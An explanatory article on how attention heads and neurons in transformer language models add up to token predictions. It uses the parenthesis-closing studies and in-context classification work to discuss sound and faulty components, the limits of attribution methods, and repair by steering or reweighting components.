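# Faulty and sound components in transformer language models: how attention heads and neurons push right and wrong tokens, and why errors arise

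## How attention heads and neurons add up to a prediction

A transformer language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. At each step it scores every piece in its vocabulary, and the piece with the highest score usually comes next. Most large language models have this design. They can write working programs but still fail at tasks that look trivial. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) reports that several models cannot reliably close four open parentheses in a line of code.

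Mechanistic interpretability traces a network's outputs back to the parts that produced them. Transformers suit this kind of analysis because each candidate token's score is approximately a sum of terms, one for each part of the network. When a wrong token scores highest, a researcher can list the terms and see which favoured it. Researchers disagree about how to explain such a list, in particular whether the parts that favoured the wrong token are defective.

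### From text to scores

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each model splits text in its own way. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). By contrast, ")", "))", ")))" and "))))" are each a single token in all the models that Rai and colleagues examined, so the model has to choose the number of parentheses by picking one of these tokens over the others.

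For each token, the model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2). A stack of layers then refines the vector at each position. Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part computes a vector and adds it to the one already there. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel that does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. What one part adds stays in the sum unless a later part adds its negative.

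After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by its output matrix, called the unembedding. This matrix holds one vector per vocabulary token, and the dot product of that vector with the residual stream is the token's raw score, or logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities' ratios depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit is higher than another's by one, that token is about 2.7 times as probable, whether the difference came from raising its logit or lowering the other's.

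### What one head or one neuron adds

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. A head assigns weights only to the current and earlier positions, forms a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions, and multiplies the average by its own output matrix. Code usually joins the heads' averages and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this matrix splits into one block per head, so the result is the same as if each head independently added its own vector to the residual stream.

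Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, and they too break up into a sum. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the output of such a layer, leaving out bias terms, as

FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …, with mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ).

Here x is the incoming vector, f is a fixed non-linear function, and each neuron i has a pair of vectors, kᵢ and vᵢ, that are fixed after training. The input determines only the coefficient mᵢ, which sets how strongly the neuron adds vᵢ. Multiplying vᵢ by the output matrix gives each token a score that is the same for all inputs, and mᵢ scales all of these scores together. A negative mᵢ reverses their ranking, but the neuron cannot otherwise reorder the tokens to suit the sentence.

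To test whether these lists are meaningful, Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns among the 30 top-scoring tokens of sampled neurons. In GPT-2, the students could link 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size. One neuron's list included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". This is a good reason to analyze single neurons rather than the summed output of a whole layer, for which the figure was only 11.8%, excluding stopwords and punctuation.

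In the same study, the researchers examined how a token reaches the top of the ranking, using 2,000 text samples and the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each layer. In GPT-2, when a token rose to first place and stayed there, the most favourable of the ten gave it 8.5 logits on average and the least favourable −4.9. When a leading token lost its place, the figures were 4.0 and −3.6, with a mean close to zero. So leading tokens mostly lost first place because other tokens received a stronger push, and seldom because the layer pushed them down, though some neurons in the last few layers do subtract heavily from the leading token. The overall pattern suggests that explaining an error should start with what raised the wrong token. But the researchers tracked whichever token the model ended up predicting, without checking whether it was correct, and they left out attention heads. They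 also acknowledge that several neurons together may carry a meaning that none of them has alone.

### The sum, and the normalisation at its end

Putting the pieces together gives the equation on which most of the research on component-level errors rests. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, derive it in full. Number all the vectors that enter the residual stream, starting with the original token vector, as z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. Then

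logits = W · norm(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …) = W · C₁ + W · C₂ + W · C₃ + …,

where W is the output matrix and Cⱼ is the vector zⱼ after normalisation. Each term W · Cⱼ is one component's direct contribution: a list of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, the sum has 1,057 terms if each feed-forward layer counts as one component. Counting neurons separately makes it far longer. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads and nearly 37,000 neurons.

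The awkward element is the normalisation. Just before the output matrix, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, multiplies by learned weights γ and adds a learned bias β:

LayerNorm(x) = γ (x − μ) / σ + β.

LayerNorm's division by σ makes it hard to separate the contributions of individual components, because σ depends on the whole residual stream and so on every component at once. The mean subtraction, weights and bias don't cause this problem, since they can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. Llama models use a variant, RMSNorm, that omits the mean subtraction and the bias but has the same problem.

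This difficulty does not arise when describing a single run, because σ is already a known number. Dividing each component's output by σ splits the logits exactly among the components. Chang and colleagues do this, which is why they can call their decomposition exact. With RMSNorm, the division cannot change which token has the highest logit, because it scales all the logits by the same positive factor.

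A component's direct contribution, calculated with σ frozen, can differ from the effect of removing the component, because removal changes σ and so rescales everything that remains. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this difference for each attention head of GPT-2 Small. They compared the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the actual change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed the normalisation. On 1,000 text sequences, the two differed on average by 49% of the actual change.

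That is a large error, given how little σ usually varies. Heimersheim's earlier *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) notes that σ is fairly steady between runs, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens. Both findings can hold because a small change in σ rescales a large total. Suppose one head adds 0.6 to a token's logit and the other components add 30. If removing the head lowers σ by 1%, the remaining 30 grows to 30.3, and the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 0.6. The gap between two rival tokens changes much less because both logits rise together, so the 49% does not carry over directly to studies that compare the right token with a wrong one.

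Baroni and colleagues also showed that the models can work without this complication. They replaced σ with a constant, one normalisation layer at a time, and retrained GPT-2 briefly after each step. Prediction loss on a filtered test set rose by only 0.03 to 0.10, and the mismatch between direct contribution and true effect fell to zero. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reached comparable losses with a different procedure. But the altered models were overconfident, because removing normalisation disabled a few neurons in GPT-2's last layer that adjust the prediction's confidence through σ. These neurons raise or lower all logits about equally, so they appear to do nothing in a list of direct contributions. Knocking out three of them in GPT-2 Medium raised the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

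### Observing a component and intervening on it

Lincroft and colleagues divide the field's methods into observational methods, which describe the model's internal state without changing it, and interventional methods, which change that state and measure the effect on the output.

Direct contribution is one of the observational methods. It grew out of the logit lens, which takes the residual stream partway through the model, skips the remaining layers, multiplies it by the output matrix, and lists the tokens with the highest logits. Rai and colleagues apply the same multiplication to the output of a single head or neuron, which other authors call direct logit attribution. From here on, a component "promotes" a token when its direct contribution raises that token's logit.

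The method takes little compute and covers thousands of components in one run, but it misses any effect a component has through later components. In a toy example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". The neuron may be the only one of the two that shows a direct contribution to "Prize", even though it would not respond without the head.

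The logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to intermediate layers, can also mislead. That matrix is fitted to the final layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. So a meaningless list of tokens from an early layer is poor evidence that the layer contributes nothing.

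Ablation, the simplest intervention, removes a component's output to see whether the model's answer changes. A crude way to do this is to set the output to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda think it slightly better to substitute the component's average output over many texts, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Both methods can put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and the damage may then come from that unusual state rather than from losing the component. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, also lists random values and values taken from another input as replacements.

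Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another prompt. For example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the component's output, and substitutes it during a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carried information about the landmark. This test is more precise than ablation because the two prompts differ only in the landmark. For the same reason, it misses components that respond only to what the prompts share, such as one that prepares the model to name some city.

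The direction of the transfer matters too. Copying an output from a prompt the model gets right into one it gets wrong tests whether that output is enough to restore the right answer. Copying the other way tests whether the answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different questions. If an answer requires two components together, restoring only one does not recover the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either component is enough alone, restoring one recovers the answer and corrupting one leaves it intact, so the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the corrupted component played no part. Self-repair, in which later components make up for part of an ablation, has a similar effect.

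Steering changes a model's activations while it runs in order to improve its output. Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of chosen components by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0. Geva and colleagues raised the coefficients of ten GPT-2 neurons whose lists of promoted tokens looked harmless, then tested the model on 1,225 prompts that tend to produce abusive text. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Such experiments show that the chosen components can change the output, but not whether their weakness caused the problem in the first place.

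### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model has to complete `print(str(str(123`, where the right token is ")))", and only three components, A, B and C, matter. The following invented numbers are their direct contributions with σ frozen.

| | ")" | "))" | ")))" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Component B | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Component C | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
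| Sum with A doubled | 1.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

A pushes towards the right token, ")))", by two logits. B and C each push towards "))" by one and a half logits, so the wrong token ends up one logit ahead. Among these three candidates, "))" then has a probability of about 72%, against 27% for ")))".

Doubling A's output adds 3.0 to the right token's logit and 1.0 to the wrong token's. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion, because A raises both. The net gain of two logits turns the right token's deficit of one into a lead of one, and the probability of ")))" rises to about 73%. The right token takes the lead once A's output is multiplied by more than 1.5.

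Knocking out B instead of strengthening A also makes the right token win, with totals of 1.0, 3.0 and 3.5. Knocking out C works too. We could therefore say that A is too weak or that B or C is at fault, and a successful experiment would support each diagnosis. The calculation also assumes that the outputs of B and C stay the same when A changes. In a real network, a component in a later layer takes the output of earlier ones as part of its input, so its own output may well change.

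Research on real models has produced five competing explanations of why a model predicts the wrong token. Rai and colleagues argue that models contain sound mechanisms, which promote the correct token across several kinds of input, but that unreliable, faulty mechanisms that promote incorrect tokens sometimes outweigh them in the final sum. A narrower explanation is that a few attention heads cause the errors. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces wrong answers on negated sentences to heads in the later layers. A third possibility is that the model has no reliable mechanism for the task, only partial rules that leave some cases uncovered. Fourth, the same components may promote the right token on some inputs and the wrong one on others, in which case there is no separate faulty part to remove. Finally, a component that works against the right token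 in one case may improve the model's predictions in many others.

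## Balanced parentheses: what each head and neuron predicts

The idea that unreliable components outweigh reliable ones comes from a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Rai and colleagues, which studied one small task, closing the parentheses at the end of a line of Python. They chose it because surveys had found such basic syntax errors even in code generated by GPT-4. The task also makes the sum of components easy to inspect, because the right token has only three obvious alternatives.

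### The task and the models' accuracy

Each prompt follows one of four templates. It opens with a comment, such as `#print the string 454`, and its second line stops just before the closing parentheses.

| Sub-task | Second line of the prompt | Right token |
|---|---|---|
| One parenthesis | `print(454` | ")" |
| Two parentheses | `print(str(454` | "))" |
| Three parentheses | `print(str(str(454` | ")))" |
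| Four parentheses | `print(str(str(str(454` | "))))" |

Miller, Rai and Yao found such a comment necessary for the same task in an earlier paper, *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025). Without it, a model could reasonably keep adding digits to the number.

Each sub-task has 350 prompts for training, 150 for choosing settings and 150 for the final test. Within a sub-task, the prompts differ only in the number, which is between 100 and 999. A model could in principle write "))" twice instead of the expected single token "))))", but the researchers found that models that don't use the single token hardly ever balance the line.

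The seven models range from 124 million to about 7 billion parameters, and the newest date from 2023. Their accuracy was as follows.

| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
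| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Model size doesn't explain these results. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, fails on every three-parenthesis prompt, while the much smaller GPT-2 Medium gets 93% of them right. Llama2-7b gets every three-parenthesis prompt right but only 1% of the four-parenthesis prompts.

GPT-2 Small's 49% accuracy on three parentheses is also odd because the prompts differ only in a number, which has nothing to do with how many parentheses are open. The digits must therefore determine which prompts the model gets right. That would make sense if the logits of ")))" and the strongest competing token are so close that a small contribution from the digits can change which is higher.

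### Scoring each component by itself

Rai and colleagues measured how accurately each attention head predicts the right closing token on its own. They took the head's direct contribution at the last position of the prompt and compared the logits it gave the four closing tokens. The head counted as correct on a prompt if the right token's logit was at least as high as each of the other three. Its accuracy on a sub-task is the share of the 350 training prompts on which it was correct.

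They scored neurons the same way, but only those likely to affect the answer. A neuron qualified if at least one of the four closing tokens was among the 50 highest or 50 lowest in its fixed list of token scores.

The paper uses these scores to define a sound mechanism. If a component reaches 70% on more than one sub-task, the researchers interpret it as the "prediction head" of a mechanism that generalises. The term allows for a late component's dependence on computation in earlier layers, which they did not try to trace. They treat the remaining contributors as implementing faulty mechanisms, so "faulty" covers both a head that consistently pushes a wrong answer and a head whose output has little to do with parentheses.

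The next table gives the number of components that reached 70% on exactly one, two, three or four sub-tasks. No neuron reached 70% on more than two.

| Model | All heads | Heads: 1 | Heads: 2 | Heads: 3 | Heads: 4 | Neurons: 1 | Neurons: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 155 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 235 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 365 | 1 |
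| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 626 | 3 |
| Llama2-7b | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 391 | 5 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 852 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1,893 | 2 |

Few heads are sound by this standard. Of the 5,520 heads in the seven models, 24 reach 70% on two or more sub-tasks, and only two reach it on three or more. The heads that generalise best tend to be in the later layers.

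The neurons make up an even smaller share of their total, and the paper overstates that share. It gives GPT-2 Small 9,216 neurons, which is the number of layers (12) times the width of the residual stream (768). The feed-forward layers are four times as wide, so the model has 36,864 neurons. The paper's total for CodeLlama is also too low, because it allows for only 4,096 neurons per layer, yet the paper lists neuron 9,695 of layer 27 among those that generalise.

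### Two heads that outperform their models

Two heads provide the best evidence that a model can contain the right answer and still fail. Researchers name heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so L30H0 is head 0 in layer 30.

CodeLlama's L30H0 ranks the right token first on almost 100% of the prompts in all four sub-tasks, while the full model averages 96%. The head's test is somewhat easier, because the right token only has to rank above three others, whereas for the model it has to rank above the whole vocabulary. Even so, the head's accuracy stays near 100% on the four-parenthesis prompts, where the model's falls to 87%.

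In GPT-2 XL, head L30H16 reaches at least 70% accuracy on each of the one-, two- and three-parenthesis sub-tasks, while the model as a whole gets no three-parenthesis prompt right. On at least 245 of the 350 training prompts for the three-parenthesis sub-task, this head gives ")))" a higher logit than any other closing token, yet the sum of all the components gives another token the highest logit. This is evidence against the explanation that GPT-2 XL fails because it cannot tell three open parentheses from two.

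Where these heads attend is consistent with the idea that they track open parentheses. In the examples from Rai and colleagues, L30H0 mainly attends to the name of a function whose parenthesis is still open, and L30H16 mainly attends to an unclosed parenthesis. L30H2, a CodeLlama head that does not reach 70% on any sub-task, spreads its attention over many tokens, with most of it on the marker at the start of the text.

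A head could get the number of closing parentheses right by attending to just one such position. In `print(str(str(12)`, the innermost call that is still open is the first `str`, at depth two, and the line needs two more parentheses. This depth always equals the number of missing parentheses, because every call that encloses an open call is also open. If earlier layers have stored each call's depth at its position, a late head only has to find the innermost open call and turn its depth into a closing token. Neither paper establishes that the models do this.

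The four templates cannot show whether a head tracks open parentheses or something simpler. No prompt contains a parenthesis that is already closed, so the right answer is always one more than the number of times `str` appears, and it rises with the length of the prompt. A head that responded only to length could score 100% on all four sub-tasks.

The earlier study by Miller and colleagues tested CodeLlama on more varied prompts. These were 168 lines with 2 to 12 open parentheses, some already closed, using `str`, `list` and `set`. L30H0 again promoted the right number of closings, and it attended to the innermost unclosed call. Length alone would not produce that result, so this is good evidence that this head, at least, has a general ability to track open parentheses.

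A second head in the same model, L27H24, attends to the same place but promotes "))" whether the line needs two, three or four parentheses. Miller and colleagues call this "incorrect knowledge association", meaning that the head attends to the relevant call but links it to the wrong token. L27H24 is one of the two heads that help most when the line needs two parentheses, but it works against the right answer when the line needs three or four.

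But the model usually gets the right answer despite L27H24. In the earlier study, CodeLlama correctly completed all 56 lines that needed two closing parentheses, all 28 that needed four, and 76.2% of the 84 that needed three. All 20 errors came on lines with nine to eleven open parentheses, whereas no line that needed four closing parentheses had more than eight open ones. Miller and colleagues suggest that long lines are harder because the model has to count more opening and closing parentheses. L27H24 also favours "))" on short lines, so its bias alone cannot explain the errors on long ones.

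### Why a neuron can favour only two of the four answers

An attention head such as L30H0 can rank the four closing tokens differently from prompt to prompt, but a feed-forward neuron cannot, because its vector is fixed and only its coefficient varies.

Suppose a neuron's vector gives the four tokens these invented scores: −3 for ")", 0 for "))", 2 for ")))" and 3 for "))))". Any positive coefficient puts "))))" first, while any negative one reverses the order and puts ")" first. The two middle tokens never come first. A single neuron can therefore favour at most two of the four answers.

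Rai and colleagues found neurons that promote different tokens depending on the sign of their coefficient. In CodeLlama, neuron 11 of layer 19 (L19N11) has ")" among the ten lowest tokens in its list and both ")))" and "))))" among the 50 highest. Its coefficient averages −1.04 on one-parenthesis prompts, which raises ")", and 1.29 on four-parenthesis prompts, which raises "))))". The neuron reaches 70% accuracy on both sub-tasks. Earlier studies had mostly interpreted neurons by the tokens at the top of the list, and would have missed that this neuron also raises ")".

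How far a coefficient can fall below zero depends on the model's design. GPT-2 and Pythia use the GELU activation function, which never goes below about −0.17, so their neurons can reverse a ranking only weakly. Llama models multiply their activation function's output by a second term that can be large and of either sign, which is how L19N11's coefficient reaches −1.04. This may be one reason two-answer neurons are somewhat more common in the two Llama models, though the counts are too small to confirm this.

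L19N11 cannot raise "))))" without also raising ")))", because both have high scores in its list. This is the clearest case of noisy promotion. The neuron still helps on four-parenthesis prompts, since it raises "))))" more. On a three-parenthesis prompt, a positive coefficient would raise the wrong "))))" more than the correct ")))".

### How selective the components are

A component can rank the right token first and still support wrong ones. To measure that support, Rai and colleagues ran a second test with a stricter definition of "promote". In this test, a component promotes a token if the token's logit is at least half of the component's highest logit over the whole vocabulary. For example, a head whose highest logit is 4.0 promotes every token at 2.0 or above, so it can promote several closing tokens at once.

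For each closing token they assembled a balanced set of prompts. In half of them the token was the right answer, and the other half came evenly from the three remaining sub-tasks. They then calculated two figures for each component:

- recall, the share of prompts needing the token on which the component promoted it;
- precision, the share of the component's promotions of the token that were correct.

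Averaged over the four sub-tasks, most heads and neurons had low recall and low precision in all seven models. A small group had high recall, but no head or neuron had high precision. Even L30H0, the most accurate head in the study, regularly gives substantial support to wrong closings. The researchers conclude that the models' answers come from many unselective components, each of which slightly favours the right token.

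A component can have high recall without distinguishing the sub-tasks at all. For example, a head that promotes all four closing tokens whenever a line of code is ready to close would have 100% recall on every sub-task, but 50% precision, because half of the prompts in each set call for the token. Such a head would be useful because it helps parentheses outrank digits and commas, but it would not help the model choose between ")))" and "))))". The ranking test can distinguish it from a head that raises all four tokens but favours the right one, which recall and precision alone cannot do.

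These results show no sharp division between sound and faulty components. Even the soundest heads are noisy, and a component that counts as faulty may still push the right token up on most prompts. Sound components differ from faulty ones in how often they push the right token up more than any other token.

### What a high score on one sub-task can mean

The ranking test has a weakness, which the paper does not present as a finding, because each sub-task has only one right answer. On all 350 three-parenthesis prompts, for example, the answer is ")))". A component that always ranks ")" above the other closings will score 100% on the one-parenthesis sub-task and 0% on the others, even if its output does not depend on the parentheses in the prompt. Chang and colleagues call a component with such a constant preference label-biased.

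Rai and colleagues describe components that do well on a single sub-task as specialised. But these components would get the same score if they promoted the same token for every input.

This is almost unavoidable for neurons. As long as a neuron's coefficient keeps the same sign, the same one of the four tokens ranks first on every prompt, so the neuron scores exactly 100% on one sub-task and 0% on the other three. Many coefficients probably do keep their sign, because the prompts are so alike. The 1,893 single-task neurons in Pythia may therefore include a great many that qualify only because they give one closing token a higher score than the other three.

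Some of the single-task heads also seem to have fixed preferences. Such heads do exist, since CodeLlama's L27H24 always promotes "))". Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further on code, and the head in the same position in Llama2-7b reaches 70% only on the two-parenthesis task, as a head with a fixed preference for "))" would. CodeLlama's L0H0 does well only on the one-parenthesis task. It is in the first layer, so its input is the original token vectors, with no count from an earlier layer. The simplest explanation is that it has a fixed preference for ")".

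The scores on four parentheses are suspicious for the same reason. More than a dozen heads in GPT-2 XL reach 70% on that sub-task alone, yet the model gets every prompt wrong. Pythia has only two such heads and gets 83% right. GPT-2 XL may have many good heads that noisier ones outweigh. But if those heads favour "))))" on every prompt, their success on this sub-task doesn't show whether the model can recognise four open parentheses.

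This objection does not apply to most heads. A head that always favoured the same one of the four tokens would score 100% on one sub-task, but across CodeLlama, Llama2-7b and Pythia combined, fewer than one head in thirty scores even 70% on any. Most heads' rankings must therefore change with the digits, or change with the number of open parentheses in a way that is mostly wrong.

A head that always ranks the same token highest cannot do well on two sub-tasks, because it would have to change its ranking when the nesting changes. The researchers therefore have good reason to require success on more than one sub-task before they call a mechanism sound.

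It is still a weak requirement, because the 350 prompts in a sub-task are nearly identical. A head that consistently favours one answer within each sub-task, regardless of which answer is right, would have a one-in-four chance of being right on each sub-task. Among such heads that are right on at least one sub-task, about 38% would be right on two or more and about 0.6% on all four.

In the seven models, 169 heads reach 70% on at least one sub-task. By luck of this kind, about 65 of them would reach it on two or more, but only 24 do. About one would reach it on all four, and one does. The calculation is crude because real heads do not promote tokens at random, and heads that always promote the same ones would lower the number that reach 70% on two or more. But it means the counts alone are not evidence of sound mechanisms.

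Two findings besides the count support L30H0. It attends to a relevant position, and it favours the right number of closings on the more varied prompts that Miller and colleagues used. For GPT-2 XL's L30H16, the only such evidence is its attention pattern. Testing L30H16 with closed parentheses, other functions and lines of different lengths within each sub-task would show whether its success on three parentheses is more than a coincidence.

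### Size and cause

The two tests can't show that faulty components outweigh sound ones, because neither measures how much a component adds to the logits. Each test compares a component's logits only with one another, so a head whose highest logit is 0.01 can get the same result as one whose highest logit is 5. Rai and colleagues therefore proposed overshadowing as a hypothesis and then tested it by amplifying reliable components with a method they call RASteer.

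For each head and each layer in CodeLlama, Miller and colleagues subtracted the logit of a likely wrong token, with one parenthesis too few, from the logit of the right one. A few heads accounted for most of the positive difference. Only a few heads had a negative difference, and it was small. On the two- and three-parenthesis prompts, the largest negative contributions came from whole feed-forward layers.

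On average, then, the opposition to the right token in CodeLlama does not come from a large number of bad heads. But these averages mix prompts that the model got right with those it got wrong, so they do not show what caused the 20 errors. Finding the cause would require comparing the amounts on failed and successful prompts.

In the same study, the logit lens applied to the residual stream showed that "))" typically entered the top ten tokens at layer 18 and ranked first at layer 25 of 32. On prompts that needed three or four parentheses, the right token did not rank first until the last few layers. This late appearance leaves little room for later components to correct a mistake, and it fits the finding that the highest-scoring heads are near the end of the network.

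*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds an ablation test of a single correct closing-bracket prediction. On the prompt "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The paper divides the model's weight matrices into smaller pieces and traces the prediction to 158 of them. The two pieces that contributed most to ">" are in feed-forward layers. Removing one lowered the probability to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046.

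These figures also allow a rough check on the assumption that contributions add up. If the removals lower only the logit of ">", its log-odds (natural log) should fall by the same amount. The two separate removals lower the log-odds by about 1.86 and 1.32, a total of about 3.18, and removing both lowers them by 3.22. The two effects therefore add up almost exactly for this one prompt. However, the model predicted this bracket correctly, and the effects might not add up as well when it makes an error.

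A circuit can explain an error in a way that scores for separate components cannot. Weight-sparse transformers are trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that researchers can follow the few remaining connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) traces how one such model tracks nested lists in code. Some components detect opening brackets. A head in layer 2 averages their signals over the preceding text and writes the result into one channel of the residual stream, where a larger value means deeper nesting. A head in layer 4 uses that value to determine how many brackets should close the list.

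Because the circuit takes an average, its weak points are predictable. A long list dilutes the signal from the opening brackets, and the researchers could make the model close a nested list with a single "]" by making the list longer. An unmatched opening bracket earlier in the text can also cause errors. In the long-list case, the same components that give the right answer on a short list produce the wrong one, with no rival mechanism overriding them. A test with only short lists would therefore class them as sound.

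## Strengthening reliable components: what it repairs and what that shows

If a model contains reliable heads that others outweigh, scaling up the outputs of the reliable ones should correct its errors. Rai and colleagues tested this on parentheses, a year after Chang and colleagues tried a similar repair on text classification. Both repairs worked, and accuracy on some parentheses tasks rose from 0% to about 100%. But even a large improvement does not establish why the model was wrong, because a repair can work for reasons other than the hypothesis behind it.

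### Good, bad and label-biased components

Chang and colleagues studied in-context learning, in which a model reads a few solved examples in its prompt and then answers a new case. They tested four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether a news item is about sport or business. Each prompt contained three or four solved examples. The researchers scored each attention head and each whole feed-forward layer separately. They treated the label with the highest logit in a component's direct contribution as that component's answer.

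Some components were more accurate alone than the full model. In Llama-2-7B, the best component for each task was right 66.6% of the time on average, against 61.2% for the full model. The worst was right 24.5% of the time, below the 41.7% expected from guessing. Between 23% and 30% of components, depending on the model, were label-biased, meaning they predicted the same label for all 2,000 test cases. Even when every example in the prompt was positive, the component most biased towards "negative" still predicted "negative" every time.

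The best component's lead is partly luck, because the researchers picked it from more than a thousand using the same test cases they scored it on. Two checks show that luck explains only a little of the lead. In a copy of Llama-2-7B with random weights, the best component reached 55.2% on film reviews, compared with 91.7% in the trained model. A component picked for its accuracy on film reviews also scored 94.9% on a separate set of Yelp reviews, where the full model scored 84.7%. The lead shrinks in stronger models, from 5.4 points in Llama-2-7B to 0.7 in Llama-3-8B.

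A comparison of two prompts supports the idea of hidden ability more directly. Both prompts were for classifying news items by topic, and they differed only in a line break, yet Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 39% with one and 89% with the other. The accuracies of its components were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two prompts. Even with the worse prompt, the best components were right more than 70% of the time, so the model's failure can't be due to a lack of components that distinguish the topics.

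Whether a component is good or bad also depends on the task. Chang and colleagues gave Mistral-Instruct-7B two similar sets of problems, one asking for the more plausible of two options and the other for the less plausible. The model scored 76.8% on the first set and 40.6% on the second. Components that did well on one set tended to do badly on the other (correlation −0.60). The worst component on the first set scored 58.7% on the second, well above the full model's score. Such a component seems to do much the same thing on both sets, though the right answer changes.

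### Learning a weight for each component

To make use of the good components, Chang and colleagues gave every component a weight:

logits = w₁(W · C₁) + w₂(W · C₂) + w₃(W · C₃) + …

All the weights start at 1, which reproduces the original model. The researchers put three or four of 24 labelled examples in the prompt and used the rest to adjust the weights so that the right labels became more probable. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes those that don't help towards zero. A weight can also become negative, which makes a reliably wrong component useful.

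The weights apply only to the direct contributions, after the model has finished running. They don't change any component's input, so the effects are additive here. Training takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks. "Calibration" is a simpler method that learns one weight per label from the same examples and applies these weights to the model's final probabilities, without using the components.

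| Model | 3 or 4 examples in prompt | 24 examples in prompt | Calibration | Component reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.2% | 63.8% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7% | 73.5% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 75.0% | 72.7% | 77.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.3% | 77.9% | 79.0% | 79.5% |

For Llama-2-7B, reweighting gains 6.0 points over putting all 24 examples in the prompt, but calibration alone gains 3.9 of those points. Calibration also gains 4.5 of the 5.1 points for Mistral and 1.1 of the 1.6 for Llama-3-8B, though only 0.7 of the 2.2 for Llama-2-13B. So in three of the four models, most of the improvement could come from correcting a general preference for certain labels, which doesn't require knowing which components are reliable.

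Reweighting beats calibration by a statistically significant margin in all four models, although the margin averages only 1.2 points. The advantage is largest on news topics, where Llama-2-7B scores 71.1% with 24 examples in the prompt, 78.4% with calibration and 88.1% with reweighting.

Removing the worst components helped much less. When Chang and colleagues removed the 50 worst from Llama-2-7B, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 72.6% on news topics but fell from 75.8% to 72.3% on film reviews. Removing the 50 best lowered accuracy to 26.8% and 53.4%. The model depends heavily on its good components, but its errors on these tasks don't come mainly from the 50 worst.

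### Later uses of reweighting

Two years later, *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to UltraMedical, a version of that model fine-tuned on medical text. In one task, the models had to decide whether a term in a patient's record was jargon. UltraMedical got only 53.1% right, where guessing would give 50%, because it labelled too many ordinary words as jargon. Reweighting raised its score to 56.1% but lowered the general model's from 58.8% to 57.8%. On a second task, choosing the right definition of a term, reweighting changed each model's score by less than one point.

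UltraMedical's improvement came from weakening components. Training reduced the weights of head L30H27 and feed-forward layer 29 to almost zero, because both pushed strongly towards the answer "jargon". Yet both are among the most accurate components on the definition task, so selecting components to strengthen by their accuracy on that task would have included them.

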